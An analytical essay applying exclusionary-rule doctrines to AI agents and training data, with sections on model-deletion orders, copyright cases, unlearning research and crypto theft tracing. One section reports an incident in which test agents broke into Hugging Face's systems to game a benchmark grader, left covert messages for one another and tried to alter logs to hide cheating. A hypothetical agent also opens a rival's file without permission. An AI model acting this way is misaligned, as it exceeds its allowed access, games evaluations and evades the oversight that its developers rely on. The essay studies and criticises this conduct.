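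The modern reply is that exclusion deters illegal searches, because officers have less reason to make a search that cannot help convict anyone. Excluding only the evidence found in the search itself would not achieve this, since officers could still search illegally for leads. The rule also seems to let fairly few suspects go free. Research that the Supreme Court cited in *Leon* estimated that illegal searches led to the release of between 0.6% and 2.35% of people arrested for felonies, although the Court added that this could still be a large number of people.

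Deterrence also explains most of the exceptions. If the police would have found the evidence lawfully, allowing it leaves them no better off than if they had obeyed the law. But the threat of exclusion does little to deter officers who want to seize drugs or harass someone and do not care about a conviction. Exclusion also gives no remedy to innocent people, who have no trial at which evidence could be excluded. Those people need compensation, or discipline for the officers.

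England gives judges more discretion. In 1861 an English judge said of evidence, "if you steal it even, it would be admissible", and the courts largely kept to that view for more than a century. Under section 78 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, a judge may now exclude prosecution evidence if admitting it would make the proceedings too unfair. Judges can take an illegal search into account, but they do not have to exclude evidence because of it. In *R v Khan* (1996), police had secretly attached a listening device to a house in Sheffield and recorded a visitor discussing a heroin shipment. The recording was essentially the whole case against him, and the House of Lords let the prosecution use it. Section 76 of the same Act requires judges to exclude confessions obtained by oppression, but prosecutors can still use facts that the police discovered as a result.

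### An agent that opened the wrong file

No court has extended these rules to the conclusions of a private company's AI agent. A company could still adopt similar rules for its own agents, or agree to them with customers and competitors. Suppose a city invites sealed bids for a translation contract, with bids due the following Monday.

On Monday a company's agent calculates its costs and saves a draft bid of $97,000. On Tuesday it opens a rival's file on a shared server, although it has no right to. The file shows that the rival will bid $94,000. It also shows that a software supplier both companies use will announce a price cut on Friday, which would save the agent's company $2,000.

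| Conclusion | Can the agent use it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Its costs justify a bid of $97,000 | Yes | Independent source: it saved the draft before opening the file |
| A bid of $93,500 would beat the rival | No | It comes directly from the file |
| Its costs will fall by $2,000 | From Friday | Inevitable discovery: it already receives the supplier's announcements |

The agent should therefore bid $95,000, and will lose to the rival. Timing matters more here than in most criminal cases, because early knowledge of a price cut can be worth money, whereas a murder jury does not care whether searchers would have found the body three hours later. If the agent could use that knowledge on Wednesday to sign another contract, it would still profit from opening the file.

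Attenuation might apply to information the rival shares later. Suppose the companies' lawyers meet to settle the rival's complaint, and three months afterwards the rival proposes a joint bid and sends its own cost figures. The meeting would not have happened without the intrusion, but the rival chose freely to share the figures, as Wong Sun chose to return. The three months should matter little by themselves, because a file in an agent's storage stays complete, while a person may forget most of a document in that time.

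The good-faith exception would become relevant if the server's access list had wrongly shown that the agent was allowed to open the file. Punishing the agent's company might deter nothing, as in *Herring*. But the rival would still suffer if the agent undercut it, so a rule meant to keep competition fair should exclude the price anyway.

### Why an independent source is hard to prove

Suppose that on Wednesday the agent reviews its costs again, finds several savings and arrives at a bid of $93,900. Even if every saving is real and the written calculation doesn't mention the rival, the agent may have looked for savings only because it knew its draft bid was too high, and it may have stopped looking once the bid was below $94,000.

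A language model produces its output from everything in its context, the text it is working with. While the rival's price is there, nobody can be confident that it did not affect the output. The model's written reasoning may leave out what influenced the output, and it is hard to verify that the model followed an instruction to ignore the price. Deleting the file from the context helps only if someone also deletes every note and summary that drew on it. Labels that track information inside an agent might show what to delete.

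People cannot forget on command either, and the agents in *Murray* remembered the bales. But a court could read their warrant application to see what they had told the magistrate, who had never been inside the warehouse. The bidding agent is both the officer who looked and the magistrate who decides. Its principal can easily prove that the agent saved the $97,000 draft on Monday, but has no comparable record for Wednesday's figure.

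A fresh agent could take the magistrate's place. The company would start a new copy without the file, give it the original task and the lawful material, and use whatever bid it produces. If it arrives at $93,900 from the company's own costs, there is good evidence that the figure does not depend on the rival's price. Several things could spoil the result:

- *The instructions.* If the first agent writes them, it might ask for "savings of about $3,000" and so pass on what it learned. Someone who has not seen the file should write them, or the company should reuse Monday's.
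- *The choice of answer.* The fresh agent may give a different figure each time. If the company runs it twenty times and picks the bid just below $94,000, the rival's price has determined the choice. The company should decide beforehand to use the first answer or the median.
- *Shared memory.* A new copy is not fresh if it can read the first agent's notes, or if developers have since trained the model on the file.

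The company also should not be able to avoid the rule by having one agent read files and another write bids. US federal prosecutors once had a similar loophole, known as the silver platter doctrine, which let them use evidence that state police had seized illegally. The Supreme Court closed it in *Elkins v. United States* (1960).

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while looking for answers to a test called ExploitGym. They obtained credentials and some internal data and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

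The test's published grader checks whether an agent found the right answer and whether it did so in the intended way, so it applies a history-sensitive rule. As OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains, most of the agents already had correct answers through a different shortcut, but they had read about the published grader and expected it to reject those answers. Agents that had seen a copied answer called themselves "poisoned", according to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*, and about 700 agents took part in the attack to learn how to pass the second check. They wanted a copied answer to look like one they had earned, like an officer who searches illegally and then looks for a respectable reason to apply for a warrant. OpenAI's own version of the grader checked only the answer, so the intrusion did not improve the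 agents' scores.

OpenAI did not state in that August post, or in the technical report it published the same day, whether it had discarded the scores or deleted the data. It did block the test from running and stop all training and use of the research model mainly responsible and of models derived from it. It also moved the affected family of models into restricted storage, and set out to preserve, and then remove, files that the agents had left publicly accessible on another company's platform. Investigators need some of this material to establish what happened and whom to warn, which is a good reason to keep it for a time but not to use it in research. Stopping the derived models looks more like containment than an application of the fruit-of-the-poisonous-tree rule, since OpenAI has not suggested that those models had learned from Hugging Face's data.

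The case for discarding the scores is stronger than the case for excluding evidence from a trial. Excluding Yee's heroin deprived the court of reliable evidence. ExploitGym is supposed to measure whether an agent can find and exploit a software flaw itself, and a copied answer is not evidence of that. Discarding those scores therefore makes the measurement more accurate, whether or not it deters anyone.

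OpenAI could still keep some results. If it can confirm from the logs that an agent solved a task before seeing any other agent's notes or looking for the answer, that solution has an independent source. For the other tasks, OpenAI could run fresh agents, provided they were really isolated. The agents in this incident were supposed to work separately but left messages for one another. When OpenAI rebuilt the system they were using, the messages were erased, but the agents began leaving new ones.

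It would also be hard to establish which answers are clean because there are so many transcripts. The research groups METR and Redwood Research, which reviewed the incident, relied heavily on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although agents running that model had taken part in the intrusion. According to iTnews, the groups could not rule out that the model had lied to them.

Deterrence may work better on agents in training than on police officers, because training directly reinforces whatever earns a reward. OpenAI found that one agent had received a high reward for copying a hidden program it was supposed to recreate. Refusing credit for copied answers would remove that incentive, and OpenAI says it is making more use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task. But these agents attacked Hugging Face because they expected such a grader. Some also tried to erase or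 alter their records to hide their cheating. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. A grader that judges how an agent got its answer depends on those logs, so the agent must not be able to change them.

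## Data taken unlawfully and the models trained on it

The effects of training an AI model on unlawfully copied data are hard to undo. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers inside the model, and each example slightly affects many of them. A developer can therefore delete the data afterwards and keep most of the benefit.

### Why nobody can give data back

If an agent copies the photographs on Anna's camera, she still has them, so getting the copies back would give her nothing she lacks. She wants the agent's principal to stop holding and using the copies, so deletion is the nearest equivalent to giving them back. Tokens are digital too, but only one person at a time can spend them, so they fit the rules for physical things like cameras better than copied photographs do.

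Courts have also been reluctant to treat information as property. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a student at Liverpool University got hold of an exam paper before the exam, meaning to read it and put it back. An English court held that he had not stolen the information in it, because confidential information was not property for the purposes of theft.

Other branches of law protect data instead, and several may apply to the same file. Suppose an agent copies a restaurant guide's website and files, and its principal sells the result to an honest buyer.

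| Source of protection | What it covers in the file | Does it bind the honest buyer? |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | The reviews, but not facts such as addresses | Yes, if the buyer copies the reviews again |
| Privacy law | The owners' private phone numbers | In the EU, the buyer needs its own legal basis for using them |
| Contract | Whatever the website's terms restrict | Usually not, because the buyer never agreed to them |
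| Trade-secret law | An unpublished list of next year's awards, if the guide took reasonable care to keep it secret | Once the buyer knows, or should know, how the seller got it |

So nobody can say in general whether the buyer has good title to the file. The buyer may be free to use the addresses, liable for copying the reviews, and safe using the awards list only until the guide sends a warning. Laws against hacking do not settle the question either, because a statute like the one in *Amazon v. Perplexity* mainly governs who may enter a computer, not who may keep data taken from it.

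### The first model-deletion orders

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, introduced model deletion in a case against Cambridge Analytica. The company had collected Facebook users' personal data through an app after telling them it would not collect identifying information. It used the data to train algorithms for targeting political and commercial advertisements. The FTC's *Final Order*, issued in November 2019, required the company to destroy the data and "any algorithms or equations, that originated, in whole or in part," from it. The order also banned the company from receiving any benefit from the data.

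The Cambridge Analytica case was a weak test of the new remedy. The company did not oppose the FTC's request for judgment, and it had closed in 2018, so The Hill's *FTC rules Cambridge Analytica engaged in ‘deceptive practices’ with Facebook data mining* called the practical effect unclear.

Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever, was still in business. The FTC alleged that it had misled users about whether it used their photos for face recognition, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* treated three kinds of material differently:

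- Everalbum had 30 days to delete the photos and videos of users who had asked to close their accounts.
- It had 90 days to delete "face embeddings", the strings of numbers its software computed from faces, but it could keep those of users who expressly consented.
- It had 90 days to delete every model it had developed "in whole or in part" with biometric data from the app's users. Here the order made no exception for users who consented, presumably because nobody could separate their contribution from everyone else's.

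Everalbum survived the order. It had closed the app in September 2020 and later renamed itself Paravision. In its compliance report a year after the order, Paravision confirmed that it had deleted the required material and described its face-recognition technology as among the highest ranked in the world. It was then selling models trained on public datasets, images of consenting employees, and images bought from suppliers who had to obtain consent. Deletion may have done the company little harm, since it already had replacements. Engineers also keep whatever they learned by building a model after they are ordered to delete it.

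Kurbo, a weight-management app owned by the company formerly called Weight Watchers, collected information from children as young as eight without their parents' permission. A court approved a settlement of the case on 3 March 2022. The FTC announced that Kurbo and its owner had to destroy any models built with the data, and the Justice Department said they had to pay a $1.5 million penalty.

*The Deletion Remedy* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) lists similar orders against companies including the camera maker Ring, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid and the security-software firm Avast. The terms varied. Ring did not have to delete its models if deletion was technically infeasible. Amazon, which the FTC accused of keeping children's voice recordings unlawfully, could keep the models it had already trained, but could not later build or improve models with recordings it had to delete. When Wilf-Townsend wrote,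 no court had ruled on when model deletion is appropriate, because companies had agreed to it in settlements or, like Cambridge Analytica, had not fought it.

### OkCupid and Clarifai

In the OkCupid case of 2026, the AI company that deleted its models, Clarifai, was not one of the companies the FTC sued. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026), Clarifai's chief executive emailed one of OkCupid's founders in September 2014 to ask for photos from the dating site. OkCupid gave Clarifai access to nearly three million, along with the users' demographic and location data. Clarifai paid nothing, though OkCupid's founders had invested in it, and no contract limited its use of the data. The site's privacy policy did not allow the transfer, and the FTC alleged that OkCupid spent years denying its part in it.

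The FTC and OkCupid's owners agreed to the *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) and filed it with the court in March. It bans the owners from misrepresenting how they collect, use, share or delete personal information, and requires them to keep records and report on their compliance. It does not require anyone to delete a photo or a model, or to pay anything, and Clarifai is not a party to it.

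The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing and had no power to fine anyone for the violations it alleged. Clarifai nevertheless certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the data. On 16 April it told the office of Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on the data, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026).

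The case shows that scrutiny can lead a company to delete models, but the FTC did not order this deletion. It also shows that deletion can achieve little after a long delay. Clarifai had received the photos more than eleven years earlier, and did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them. It kept whatever it had earned from the models in that time. If the photos had been physical goods, Clarifai could not have claimed the protection of a good-faith purchaser, because it had not paid for them.

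### The case for deletion

Supporters of model deletion argue that a wrongdoer should not profit from data it took unlawfully. A company usually takes data to build something with it, so an order to delete only the data may come too late to matter. Deleting the model as well removes much of the reason for taking the data. A regulator also does not have to put a price on the model or on the loss of privacy, which courts find hard to value.

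A model can also keep causing harm after its training data is deleted, and a fine for past conduct would not stop that harm. Wilf-Townsend cites researchers who extracted more than 10,000 verbatim passages of training data from OpenAI's ChatGPT. Even a model that never reproduces its training data may infer a stranger's health or religion from patterns learned in training.

People often call the remedy "algorithmic disgorgement", but unlike ordinary disgorgement, it takes away future use of the model rather than past profits, and the victim receives nothing. That difference may help the FTC. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which the agency had used to recover money from wrongdoers, did not allow it to do so. Wilf-Townsend thinks the agency can still seek model deletion under that section, because the order concerns future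 conduct and involves no money. Margot Kaminski, who reviewed his article for Jotwell, suggests that FTC commissioners may have been building a replacement for the power they lost. That could explain why the agency kept using the remedy, but not why it invented it, since the Cambridge Analytica order came before the ruling.

### When 0.1% of the data is unlawful

Wilf-Townsend's main objection is that the usual wording amounts to a "no bad bytes" rule, under which a developer that used any unlawful data must delete the whole model, however little that data contributed and whether or not the developer knew about it. He accepts that deletion was plausibly proportionate for Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum, whose specialised models owed much of their value to the unlawful data. But one author's work can be a tiny share of a large language model's training data. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4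 on 13 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). By one count, the complete works of Shakespeare come to about 1.18 million tokens, or 0.000009% of that total.

Suppose two developers each copy the same 10,000 documents from a publisher that would have charged $20 for each. One adds them to a collection of nearly 10 million lawfully acquired documents and trains a large model. The other trains a small model on the copied documents alone. A court orders both to delete their models. The large model's developer trains a replacement without the documents, but the small model's developer has to buy them to train one.

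| | Large model | Small model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training documents taken unlawfully | 0.1% | 100% |
| Licence fees avoided | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost of a lawful replacement | $40 million | $230,000 |
| Profit lost in the meantime | $6 million | $20,000 |
| Total cost of deletion | $46 million | $250,000 |

The two developers took the same documents, but deletion costs one 184 times as much as the other, and the developer whose whole product depended on the copying pays the smaller amount. The larger cost is hard to justify as deterrence. Even if developers expected to be caught only one time in a hundred, a $20 million penalty would cancel the $200,000 they expected to save.

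The threat of deletion can also distort settlements. The large developer might rationally pay the publisher up to $46 million to keep its model, even though the documents have a market price of $200,000. Wilf-Townsend expects this problem to grow as private claimants seek deletion. The New York Times, for example, has asked a court to order the destruction of OpenAI models trained on its articles.

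A remedy in proportion to the data's contribution sounds fairer but is hard to calculate. If the large model earns $50 million in profit and the copied documents were 0.1% of its training data, their share by volume is $50,000. But suppose they were the only documents about shipping insurance, and $5 million of the profit came from an insurer that wanted a model that could answer questions about it. Then the documents produced a tenth of the profit. The most direct way to measure their contribution is to retrain the model without them and compare the results, which would cost the $40 million that the proportionate remedy was supposed to save. Developers can make cheaper estimates with small models, but the parties will probably dispute them.

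Wilf-Townsend would have courts consider how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data, how blameworthy the defendant was, how deletion would affect everyone involved, and whether a narrower remedy would work. Kaminski objects that asking about value would bring back the valuation disputes that deletion avoids. Her objection is fair, but a court often would not need a precise valuation to see that the small model depended entirely on the copied documents, or that the large model probably did not.

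### Deletion as a product recall

Christina Lee, another law professor whose work Kaminski reviews, argues that the FTC uses two different remedies under one name. In cases like Everalbum, the FTC objected to how the company got its training data. In the Rite Aid case, it also objected to what a system did. The pharmacy chain's face-recognition software had wrongly identified customers as criminals, and the FTC accused Rite Aid of using it unfairly. Rite Aid had to delete models derived from the images it collected, and to tell others who had received the data to do the same.

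Lee compares deletion for harmful use to a product recall, which depends on whether a product is dangerous, not on whether its maker acquired the parts lawfully. A recall can also start with a milder step, such as a warning or a repair. Distinguishing this remedy from deletion for unlawful acquisition is useful because the two require different evidence. A model may be dangerous enough to recall even if its training data was obtained lawfully, or harmless to use even if the data was stolen.

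Lee's practical objection applies to both remedies. Different companies may collect the data, train a model, adapt it and build products on it, so deletion may not affect the company that did wrong. If 5,000 businesses run their agents on the large model in the example, deleting it will stop all their agents, although none of the businesses copied a document. If a data broker copied the documents and sold them to the developer, the broker has no model to delete. Similarly, OkCupid allegedly broke its promise to its users but did not own the models.

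### The European Data Protection Board's three scenarios

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires a legal basis for each use of personal data, such as consent or a "legitimate interest" that the individual's rights do not outweigh. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024), a board of European privacy regulators, considered whether anyone can lawfully use a model if its developer had no legal basis for training it on people's data. It distinguished three scenarios.

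If a developer uses its own model and personal data remains in it, regulators should decide case by case whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful. If the developer relies on a legitimate interest, regulators should take the breach into account, partly because people may not have expected this use of their data. If a regulator orders the developer to delete the data, the developer cannot keep processing it in the model.

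If another company uses a model that still contains personal data, it must make its own appropriate check that the developer did not train the model unlawfully. The check should cover where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach. How thorough it must be depends on the risk to the people whose data the developer used. This resembles the test of notice for a buyer of stolen goods, except that the company must investigate even if nothing looks suspicious. For example, a business that rents a hiring agent would find it hard to defend its use of the underlying model if a regulator had publicly ruled against the developer.

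If the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it, and using it really involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to that use and the original breach should not affect it. Any new personal data that users enter needs its own legal basis, which the original breach does not affect either. Regulators have to assess whether someone could extract personal data from the model, rather than rely on the developer's assertion that it is anonymous.

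In the third scenario, a developer who takes data unlawfully and then anonymises the model could still lose the benefit, because the Board says regulators can act against the original breach. They can impose a fine, restrict the processing, or order the developer to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If that is not possible, they can order the erasure of the whole dataset or the model, provided this is proportionate, and they may consider whether retraining would be enough. This graduated approach answers much of Wilf-Townsend's objection. The opinion guides regulators but does not settle how a court would rule, and national law can be stricter. Italy's privacy code, for instance, bans the use of data processed in breach of the rules.

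### Bartz v. Anthropic

Copyright law can also treat how a developer acquired data separately from how the developer used it. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites. It had also bought millions of printed books, cut off their bindings and scanned them. It kept both kinds of copy in a central library and used some of the books to train its models.

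In June 2025, Judge William Alsup assessed each activity separately under fair use, the US exception that allows some copying without permission. He held that training the models was fair use because it was highly transformative, meaning that it used the books for a very different purpose from their original one. The authors who sued did not allege that Claude had given users infringing copies. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, since it replaced one lawful copy with another. But building a permanent library from pirated books was not fair use. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) summarises the point: fair use does not excuse the original piracy, and a later purchase does not cure it.

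Anthropic argued that it had downloaded the books for training, so the lawful purpose should cover the download too. Alsup treated the library as a separate use, because Anthropic meant to keep the books indefinitely, whether or not it trained on them. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria took the opposite approach to similar downloads, reasoning that if training was transformative, so was downloading books for it. He ruled for Meta on training, mainly because the authors had produced too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He left open a claim that Meta had shared pirated books with others while downloading them.

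Alsup's approach gives developers a clearer reason to buy their books than Chhabria's, under which a developer that expects courts to find its training lawful has less reason to care where its copies come from. But Alsup's approach can look artificial if a developer downloads a book, trains on it and deletes it immediately, without building a library.

Anthropic agreed in 2025 to settle the *Bartz* case for $1.5 billion, covering about 482,000 books, or roughly $3,100 each before legal fees. US law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 per work if the infringement is wilful, so Anthropic faced a possible award of about $360 million to $72 billion. It also agreed to destroy the pirated files, but not its models. The settlement received preliminary approval in September 2025, and Reuters reported in 2026 that a judge was considering it.

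The outcome fits Alsup's distinction, since Anthropic paid for how it acquired the books and kept what it had built with them. The settlement did not establish a rule for other developers. The size of the payment depended on the range of damages Congress had set, not on how much the books added to Claude.

Two European rulings in November 2025 addressed whether a model contains copies of its training data. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the English High Court held that an image-generating model was not an "infringing copy", because it did not store the pictures it was trained on. The court gave Getty permission to appeal. A week later, a Munich court held in *GEMA v OpenAI* that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, which they could reproduce in response to simple prompts. If a model contains copies, a court has a more direct reason to restrict or destroy it. The US Copyright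 Act goes further by allowing, but not requiring, courts to order the destruction of articles that can be used to make infringing copies.

### Models trained on other models' outputs

A developer can train a new model on text written by an older model. If the older model learned from pirated novels, the new one may benefit from them even though its developer never copied a novel. To prove infringement, an author normally has to show that the defendant had access to her work and produced something substantially similar. Mukherjee and Chang argue that proving this becomes impracticable after several generations of models. They call the result "copyright laundering" and propose a remedy based on the rule in criminal cases against using evidence derived from an illegal search.

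1. *Trigger.* A court finds that the training of an original model infringed copyright, either because the developer obtained the works unlawfully or because its use of them was not fair.
2. *Presumption.* The law then presumes that any later model "principally derived" from the original is tainted. A court would consider how much of the later model's training data came from the original, and whether the original gave it an important ability.
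3. *Rebuttal.* The later developer can show that its model has an independent and lawful origin, or that it has cured the problem by rebuilding the model or verifiably removing the influence.

If the developer cannot rebut the presumption, selling access to the model is unlawful even if nothing it produces resembles the author's work. The main argument for shifting the burden of proof to the developer is that the developer has the training records and the author does not. A developer could prepare for a claim by keeping those records.

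"Principally derived" is the hardest part to apply. Suppose a court finds that model A infringed. One developer trains model B on a dataset of which 60% came from A, and another trains model C on a dataset of which 30% came from B. Multiplying the shares, as the haircut method would for stolen coins, gives C an 18% link to A. That does not sound like enough to make C "principally derived" from A, but C might have learned all of its legal reasoning from that 18%. The share of the data may therefore be a poor measure of its importance, as with the shipping-insurance documents.

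The trigger may also be too narrow. Mukherjee and Chang require a court ruling, so a developer could settle before judgment and keep the presumption from applying to later models. But the proposal could also go further than Alsup did. He found the pirated library unlawful but the training lawful, whereas Mukherjee and Chang would treat reliance on pirated books as enough to taint a model. They try to leave the fair-use analysis of the original training unchanged, but a court following Alsup would have to decide whether copies that were lawful to train on can taint a model.

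Another objection, which Mukherjee and Chang attribute to the law professor Mark Lemley, is that such rules can suppress valuable products that do not themselves infringe. Letting developers rebut the presumption reduces that risk, but mostly for those with good records. A small company that adapts a public model may not be able to find out where the model's training data came from.

### Can a developer prove that a model has forgotten?

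Several of these rules would be easier to apply if a developer could remove the influence of particular data, which researchers call unlearning, without rebuilding the model. The most reliable method is to train again from the beginning without the data. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the computation needed by dividing the data into groups, training a separate model on each, and combining the models' answers. If there are twenty groups and the unlawfully taken documents are all in one, the developer has to retrain only one model. But the developer must set this up before training, and the combined system may perform worse than one model trained on everything.

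Other methods adjust a finished model so that it stops producing the unwanted material. They take much less computation, but the material may still be in the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025). Quantization stores a model's numbers less precisely so that it takes fewer computing resources to run. Among methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities, the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to have lost. Storing each number in only four bits raised the figure to 83%, because the adjustments had been so small that rounding removed many of them. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2025), Hu and colleagues found that a little further training on general information about the Harry Potter books could make a model reproduce passages it had supposedly forgotten.

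*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports a more durable method. The researchers first trained a model to suppress an unwanted ability, then partly scrambled a copy of it and trained the copy to imitate the suppressed model's outputs. The copy resisted attempts to restore the ability about as well as a model trained from scratch on filtered data, and took 60% to 80% as much computing power. The result is promising, but removing an ability such as arithmetic is different from removing the effect of 10,000 particular documents.

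The method also creates a puzzle for Mukherjee and Chang's proposal, because training one model on another's outputs is what they call laundering. The cleaned copy would be principally derived from a tainted model, so its developer would have to prove that the cleaning had worked. Filtering out visible traces of the original data may not remove all of its influence. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, although the lists never mentioned them, provided that both models had started from the same base.

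Better tests could catch more failures, but they cannot prove which data a model was trained on. Thudi, Jia and colleagues showed in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2022) that training with or without a particular example can produce practically the same weights. An auditor who has only the finished model therefore cannot be sure whether the example was used, just as someone who sees only two equal wallet balances cannot tell which owner stole the tokens. The developer has to prove how it trained the model, for example with records that let the auditor repeat parts of the process.

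How much proof a developer needs depends on the legal question. If a regulator wants to know whether strangers can extract Anna's photographs from a model, repeated failed attempts are useful evidence, even though they cannot rule out extraction. If a court wants to know whether the developer still benefits from having copied the photographs, those failed attempts prove very little.

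## Where tracing fails when transfers take seconds

Nobody can tell from a finished model whether its developer trained it on a particular photograph, but anyone can look up most token transfers on a public ledger. The victim of a token theft therefore starts with much better evidence. She can still end up with nothing, for any of five reasons:

- The trail branches faster than anyone can search it.
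- The value enters a shared pool or crosses to another ledger.
- A purchaser whom the law protects acquires the tokens.
- Someone uses up what the tokens bought, such as computing time.
- No person whom a court can reach stands behind the wallet.

Branching is the only problem caused mainly by speed. The others existed when money moved by cheque, although they can now arise before the victim knows about the theft.

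### A trail that doubles every twelve seconds

Ethereum adds a block of transactions to its ledger about every 12 seconds. Suppose a thief's software splits $1 million of stolen tokens evenly between two new wallets in one block, and in each later block splits each wallet's tokens evenly between two new ones. After *n* steps, 2ⁿ wallets hold the tokens. Twenty steps take about four minutes and leave 1,048,576 wallets with about 95 cents each.

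Transfers take seconds, but victims and courts work much more slowly. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) mentions a $625 million theft from the Ronin bridge in 2022 that went undetected for six days. The paper also examines 52 well-documented emergency interventions on blockchains. Where a few keyholders could act alone, the median time to contain the problem after detecting it was about 30 minutes. Committees took 60 to 90 minutes, and community votes took days or weeks.

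Someone also has to work out where the tokens went. In a test described in *Tracing the Shadows* (2026), experts using only public ledger-browsing tools took about 25 minutes to reconstruct how the proceeds of one real theft were laundered, and 8 minutes for another.

An English judge can hear an urgent application by telephone at night, but the lawyers first need evidence of the theft and of the trail. In *AA v Persons Unknown* (2019), an insurer obtained an injunction over bitcoin about two months after paying it as a ransom. In June 2022, D'Aloia, the victim of the stablecoin fraud, got permission to serve the unknown fraudsters by sending a token to their wallets. The trail had reached the Thai exchange four months earlier.

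| Event | Time taken | Number of 12-second steps |
|---|---|---|
| Experts reconstruct a trail by hand | 8 to 25 minutes | 40 to 125 |
| Keyholders contain an attack they have detected | 30 minutes | 150 |
| Someone notices the Ronin theft | 6 days | 43,200 |
| The insurer in *AA* obtains an injunction | About 2 months | More than 400,000 |

The thief's side of this comparison is unrealistic, however. The last step alone needs more than a million transfers in 12 seconds, or over 87,000 a second, which is far more than Ethereum's main ledger can process. All twenty steps together need 2,097,150 transfers, which at a cent each would cost about $21,000 in fees, or 2% of the stolen money.

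Software can also search a tree of this size. *FlowShield* (2026), which describes a laundering detector, reports an average of 0.02 milliseconds per transaction in tests on up to 450,000 transactions. At that rate, the detector would process all 2,097,150 transfers in 42 seconds, once someone had collected the data. The victim needs a rule for dividing mixed funds only once the branches merge with other people's money. Until then, every branch leads back to the theft. But she still has to act on each wallet she finds, and 95 cents is too little to justify going to court.

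### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in tokens from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai. Most of the tokens were ether, Ethereum's currency. Fortune (2026) calls this the largest financial theft ever reported and puts North Korea's total for the year at a record $2 billion. According to *RiskTagger* (2025), the thieves had tampered with the web interface of a wallet service that Bybit used. At 14:13:35 UTC, during what looked like a normal transaction, Bybit's signatories approved a change that gave the thieves control of a wallet.

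Five days later, the FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) reported that the thieves had converted some of the tokens to bitcoin and other assets and spread them over thousands of addresses on several blockchains. ForkLog and BitDegree's *Bybit CEO Says Hack Trail Is Not Cold* give later figures from Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou.

| | 4 March 2025 | 21 April 2025 |
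|---|---|---|
| Days since the theft | 11 | 59 |
| Wallets holding the converted bitcoin | 6,954 | More than 35,000 |
| Still traceable | 77% | 68.57% |
| "Gone dark" | 20% | 27.59% |
| Frozen | 3% | 3.84% |

By 4 March the thieves had turned 83% of the stolen ether into bitcoin. Based on Zhou's valuation of the whole theft at $1.4 billion, about $106 million more became untraceable between the two dates, while exchanges and other services froze about $12 million more. Bybit offered a bounty for information, but only 70 of the 5,443 tips it received were valid.

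Zhou had reason to reassure his customers, and "traceable" may be an overstatement. *LOCARD* (2026), which tests AI agents for blockchain investigations, includes a map of some of the Bybit laundering. The map goes back only three levels from the transfers it starts with, and the paper describes finding the complete network as an open challenge. Firms such as Chainalysis and TRM Labs also publish laundering figures, but they sell tracing services, so they have an interest in how the problem is presented.

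Even on Zhou's figures, Bybit had more trouble getting the stolen money frozen than tracing it. Two months after the theft, investigators could still trace more than two-thirds of the money, but services had frozen less than 4% of it.

The thieves were also much slower than the ledger allowed. Thirteen doublings would have given them 8,192 wallets in 156 seconds, but after eleven days their bitcoin was in 6,954 wallets. One likely reason is that they had to find buyers for a billion dollars' worth of ether without driving down its price. *FlowShield* found that they favoured heavily traded pairs of tokens and changed their methods from day to day. An AI agent could create wallets faster, but it would still have to find buyers.

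Victims recover much more when the tokens stay where someone can freeze them. In May 2025 thieves took $220 million from Cetus, a trading service on the Sui blockchain. Elem and Talmon describe how Sui's validators, the operators who process its transactions, refused transactions from two of the thieves' addresses. This froze $162 million, or 74% of the total. Validators holding 90.9% of the voting stake then approved a software change so that the money could be recovered.

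### Pools and bridges

Suppose ten people each put one ether into a mixer, and ten new addresses each take one out. The ledger records all twenty transfers, but there are 3,628,800 ways to match the deposits with the withdrawals. If one deposit was stolen, each withdrawal has a one-in-ten chance of being the thief's. A court could treat every withdrawal as one-tenth stolen, even though nine of the ten people are innocent.

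Investigators can narrow the possibilities if a thief is careless, such as by using the same address to deposit and withdraw. Fu and colleagues (2026), in *How Attackers Launder Funds through Mixers*, studied 27 laundering cases on Ethereum from 2020 to 2025 and found that this almost never happened. The withdrawal addresses tended to be short-lived and have little earlier history. In the Bybit case, ForkLog reports that 944 bitcoin, worth about $90 million, went through a single mixing service, Wasabi.

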